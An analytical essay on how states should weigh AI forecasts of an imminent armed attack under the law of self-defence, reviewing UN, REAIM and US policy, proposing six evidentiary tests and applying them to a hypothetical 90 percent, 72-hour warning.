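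Explanations do not reliably help. According to Kahn and colleagues, both simplistic and very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They say designs that make users verify the output themselves work best. A short paragraph of plausible reasons under a figure of 80 percent might therefore make a president less careful than the figure alone would.

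### What checking the evidence can cure

Checking works best when the problem is hidden data. If the government records where every report came from, analysts can trace each ground for the forecast to its source and could discover, for example, that four reports came from one informant. They cannot do this if an ally controls access to the informant, as with Curveball. Nor can anyone read all the material that a large model learned from.

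How much the model's reasoning matters depends on how much of the forecast the evidence can support by itself. Suppose a model puts the chance of attack at 80 percent and lists five grounds, such as cancelled leave and extra fuel deliveries. Analysts confirm all five but, judging only by these, put the chance at 30 percent. The state can defend the 30 percent to anyone who is allowed to see the evidence. The other 50 points may reflect a real pattern that people have missed, or a mistake, and confirming the five grounds again will not show which. If the list had included an order to fire, the analysts' own estimate would have been high too, and the model's reasoning would hardly have mattered.

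The grounds for an assessment can all be accurate and still mislead. A model that searches 10,000 reports for signs of war will find some, and each may be true. Analysts also have to look for evidence the model left out, such as an embassy that has not sent its staff's families home. Kahn and colleagues' findings suggest that analysts should make their own estimate before they see the model's, so that the model's estimate does not influence theirs.

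None of this helps the Security Council if the government shows it nothing, because nobody can check evidence that stays secret.

Supporters of AI in this field value it above all for finding patterns that no person could see in huge quantities of data. If such a pattern leads analysts to an intercepted order, they can rely on the order itself as evidence, without the model. But if it leads to nothing they recognise as a sign of attack, they can judge the forecast only by the model's past accuracy, and there is almost no record of that for wars between states.

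## Existing rules and proposed tests for using AI assessments

Few rules cover how a government should use an AI forecast of war. States have adopted several texts on military AI since 2023, but none deals specifically with the decision to start using force. Lawyers, courts and past inquiries have suggested tests that could fill part of the gap.

### What states have agreed

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, on 24 December 2024, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. As Roscini notes, the Assembly recalled that international law, including the UN Charter, applies at every stage of a military AI system's life. It also stressed the need for safeguards relating to human judgment and control over the use of force. Article 51 of the Charter therefore binds a government whether or not it consults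 a model. But the resolution is not legally binding and sets no test for a model's output.

Resolution 80/58 followed on 1 December 2025. The United Nations recorded 167 votes in favour and 5 against, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed. Its main practical result was three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The disarmament office must write a factual summary of the talks for the Assembly.

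In a separate resolution, the Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States and Russia opposed both texts in committee. The nuclear resolution comes closest to a rule on AI in a decision to attack, but a president who ordered a launch because of a mistaken AI forecast would still be in control in the sense the Assembly meant.

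The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, which is not legally binding. They agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses of military AI, and that armed forces should test these systems and train the people who use them. The February version also called for human control over all actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" would probably have covered a threat assessment, but the November version omitted the passage.

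The most relevant text comes from a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, REAIM (2026) declared that decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgment. It invited states to test systems for defined uses, protect their data from tampering, keep audit trails and consider crisis-communication arrangements. These recommendations cover software that only gives advice, and REAIM listed miscalculation and escalation among the risks. But the only bodies of law the document names are humanitarian law and human rights law, and it does not mention self-defence.

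Support for REAIM has also shrunk. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsements, none from the United States or China. More than 60 states, including the United States, had endorsed the 2024 version.

### American policy

The best-known national rule is Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons that can select or attack targets by themselves to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve many of them before development and again before use. But the directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", so it would not apply to software that only predicts an attack, even if the president went to war because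 of the prediction. Roscini cites the directive's requirement of transparent, auditable and explainable technology as a model for AI in self-defence.

The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles are broader. They call for all of its AI to be traceable, to have well-defined uses, and to be tested within those uses. They would cover a threat model the Pentagon ran, but they do not set out how much weight to give its output.

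President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons and ordered a review every year. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary how the Pentagon would prevent a hurried revision from endangering American troops and allies. The update was still pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published it since.

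The same order cancelled a Biden administration memorandum, NSM-25, and its associated guidance. A framework issued with NSM-25 in October 2024 barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs without warning the reader. This was probably the American rule closest to covering AI threat assessments. Trump also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, so a similar rule may exist out of public view.

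Some proposals would extend the directive to more software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, should count as a weapon system. This might bring Maven under the directive, but not a forecast that helps a president decide whether to fight, because that forecast comes before any kill chain.

Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" of military AI, and NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. These phrases concern how involved people must be, so an attentive president would satisfy both even with weak evidence.

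### Six proposed tests

No treaty or court has adopted the following tests as a set, but each has a source in law, policy or scholarship:

- People can check the evidence behind the output. Deeks and colleagues and Roscini want systems to state their grounds, and officers need to be able to open the image or message that a ground refers to.
- An independent source supports it. The ICJ warned in 1986 that many reports from one source are worth no more than that source.
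- The government knows the system's error rate. The US Supreme Court made the "known or potential" rate of error a factor in admitting scientific evidence in *Daubert*, a 1993 case, and REAIM wants states to test systems for the uses they will have.
- Officials have recorded any dissent. Just Security's proposed record for Congress would include it, along with the gaps in the intelligence.
- The government has preserved the logs. REAIM recommends audit trails and clear processes for reviews after an operation.
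- Lawyers advised on the design. This test draws on the work of Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University.

Lubin argues in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that international law concentrates on how wars start and how armies fight them, and largely neglects how states prepare for them. Designers of military software make thousands of choices in peacetime, and some are legal judgments that nobody may notice until a war. Lubin imagines a drone fleet, Emberstrike, whose designers trained it on battles in open country. In a city, it would flag people repairing rooftop antennas as suspicious and send its operators so many alerts that they would approve strikes without proper checks.

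The designers of a warning model would make similar choices. They would have to define an attack and decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each real attack the model detects. The second decision is much like setting a standard of proof, and an engineer might make it without knowing that lawyers have argued over that standard for decades.

Existing law probably does not require a lawyer to review such a model. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but Lubin points out that it is unclear whether this includes technology that is not a weapon. The United States, Israel, Iran and India have not joined the protocol. Lubin prescribes no remedy and leaves open whether states need a new treaty or a broader reading of existing ones. Having lawyers advise on the design would be a modest first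 step that a government could take alone.

### A forecast of 90 percent within 72 hours

Suppose at 6 a.m. on Monday, state A's model reports a 90 percent chance that state B will strike A within 72 hours. It gives three grounds: missile launchers have left their shelters at two bases, military radio traffic has increased sharply, and an ally's informant reports that B's leaders have approved an attack.

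A's analysts can see the launchers in satellite images, but their most experienced specialist on B thinks the activity is an annual exercise. The specialist puts the chance of a strike at 15 percent and records this disagreement. The system automatically saves its inputs, settings and answers. Its engineers tested it mostly on border skirmishes, because B has launched no major strike in the years for which A has data. No lawyer advised them, and they defined a "strike" as any fire across the border, including a single shell.

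The table shows how the six tests apply to three possible uses of the forecast.

| Test | A lead for more intelligence | Support for other evidence | Main ground for striking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable evidence | Partly met, which is enough | Met if the other evidence is checkable | Fails, because the launchers also fit an exercise |
| Independent source | Not needed yet | Fails until A removes shared reports | Fails |
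| Known error rate | Fails, at little cost | Fails, so the forecast adds little | Fails |
| Recorded dissent | Met, and useful | Met if A can answer it | Met, but it weakens A's case |
| Preserved logs | Met | Met | Met |
| Legal advice on design | Fails, at little cost | Fails until A corrects the definition | Fails |

### Using it as a lead

A should act on the warning by looking harder at B. The specialist's dissent suggests where to look, since an exercise and an attack should differ in some respects. A can check whether B has warned airlines and ships to avoid the area, as states often do before missile tests, and whether crews are mounting live warheads. It can ask the ally for access to the informant. Collectors should also look for signs that B is not preparing for war.

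None of this requires a right of self-defence, as long as A stays out of B's territory. A spy plane over B's bases would violate its sovereignty, and B might mistake the flight for the start of an attack. A could instead call B's military headquarters and ask about the launchers. It could also put its air defences on alert and move aircraft out of range.

The failed tests matter little here, because a false alarm wastes only some satellite time and a few nights' sleep. But if the model raised such alarms every week, analysts would stop taking them seriously, and B could stage activity at one base to draw A's satellites away from another.

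### Using it to support other evidence

Suppose that at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, A intercepts an order for crews at one base to mount live warheads and be ready to fire at 4 a.m. on Wednesday. Officers can read the order, check where it came from and compare it with images of the base. A now has evidence of a particular attack, and the question is how much the model's forecast adds.

The logs show that the model produced its forecast 26 hours before the intercept, so it cannot have used the order. But the forecast did rely on the informant, whose report the analysts were already counting as evidence. A quickly reruns the model without the report and gets 60 percent. It then makes another quick change, correcting the definition to count only a strike grave enough to be an armed attack, and gets 45 percent, half the original estimate.

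Nobody knows how often the model is right when it reports 45 percent in a crisis like this, so the number can add only a little to the evidence from the intercept. A would gain much more from a second intercept, images of the warheads, or a refusal by B to explain the order. The specialist should also look again, because a routine exercise would not normally involve live warheads with a firing time.

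A can test how much it depends on the model by removing the forecast from the file and asking whether the remaining evidence is clear and convincing. If it is not, the forecast is a main ground, whatever the government calls it.

Even with good evidence, A has 20 hours to demand that B stand down and go to the Security Council. If B ignores the demand and its crews are still preparing at 3 a.m. on Wednesday, A could make a strong case under the *Caroline* test, though lawyers who reject all anticipatory self-defence would not accept it.

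### Using it as the main ground for striking first

Suppose the intercept never arrives and A's prime minister wants to bomb both bases on Monday evening. A's lawyers could argue that the 90 percent forecast is well above 73 percent, the average probability that American judges equated with clear and convincing evidence. This assumes that the forecast is accurate, and A has no track record of forecasting major strikes by B to show that it is. Attacks of this kind are so rare that most alarms from even a good model would be false. Two reasonable corrections would also take the estimate below the "more likely than not" threshold.

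A would also struggle to show that force was its only option, because the 72-hour window leaves time to question B, alert the Council and strengthen defences. A would have a better argument under the looser "reasonable and objective basis" standard, but in Brandis's version the judgment must rest on all the available evidence, including the specialist's 15 percent estimate. Even if Monday was A's last chance to destroy the launchers, that would not show that B meant to fire.

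The case would still fail if the model had reported 99 percent from the same inputs, because its error rate would still be untested and its definition of a strike would still be too broad. An authenticated order to fire could change the result, but the case would then rest mainly on the order.

The most likely exception is software that detects an attack already under way. Engineers can test a missile-warning system on hundreds of real launches, so they can measure its error rate, and once missiles are in the air even the strictest lawyers accept a right to respond. Such systems still make mistakes. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles because of sunlight reflecting off clouds, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The evidence needed also depends on the response. A could reasonably fire interceptors on the system's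 warning alone, since firing at a missile that does not exist harms few people, but bombing B would need much more evidence.

### Objections to the tests

One objection to the proposed tests is that states will not comply with them. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against holding talks, and no country has agreed to show anyone its threat models. The war on Iran also suggests that a government set on fighting will ignore its own analysts, and that allies may not ask for evidence. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon now requires AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. That phrase sets no limit where the law has no specific test.

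States do not need a treaty to use the tests. Governments have their own reasons to avoid a mistaken war, and keeping logs or recording a dissent takes almost no effort. An ally could ask for the records before lending its airbases. Courts can also give states an incentive, as the ICJ did in 1986 for sending Article 51 letters. Those letters often contain little evidence, so a similar rule for AI would have to specify which records a state must keep.

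Waiting for tests does carry a risk in the 72-hour case, and some will say that a state under threat has no time for them. If the 90 percent estimate were right, and the hourly risk of attack were constant, the chance of a strike in the first 12 hours would be about 32 percent. If the specialist's 15 percent estimate were right, it would be under 3 percent. State A cannot tell which estimate is right without doing some of the checks.

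But three of the six tests need no time during the crisis. Engineers can measure error rates and get legal advice years earlier, and software can save logs automatically. The other three take hours if analysts have practised them. Roscini quotes Renic's description of speed as a "contingent" good and wants limits on the pace of AI-assisted decisions so that people have time to judge. A government that buys a faster model could use the hours it saves for checking.

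The most serious objection is that high standards favour the attacker. B could hide its orders and warheads and strike while A was still looking for evidence. But the tests restrict only the decision to strike first. A can still shelter its people, disperse its aircraft and ask allies for help while it checks the forecast, and these steps take away much of the advantage of surprise.

Low standards would also help attackers. If a forecast of a 90 percent chance of attack were enough to justify bombing, a government planning a war of aggression could build a model, choose its inputs and cite the result. Other states would have no way to tell this forecast from one made in good faith.

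This reply is weakest for a small state that could not survive the first blow, such as one with two airfields facing a neighbour with thousands of missiles. Such a state could lose the war on the first morning while waiting for an intercept that never comes, and the tests would sometimes require it to wait. The alternative is to let every state, including the small state's neighbour, start a war on evidence that nobody else can check.
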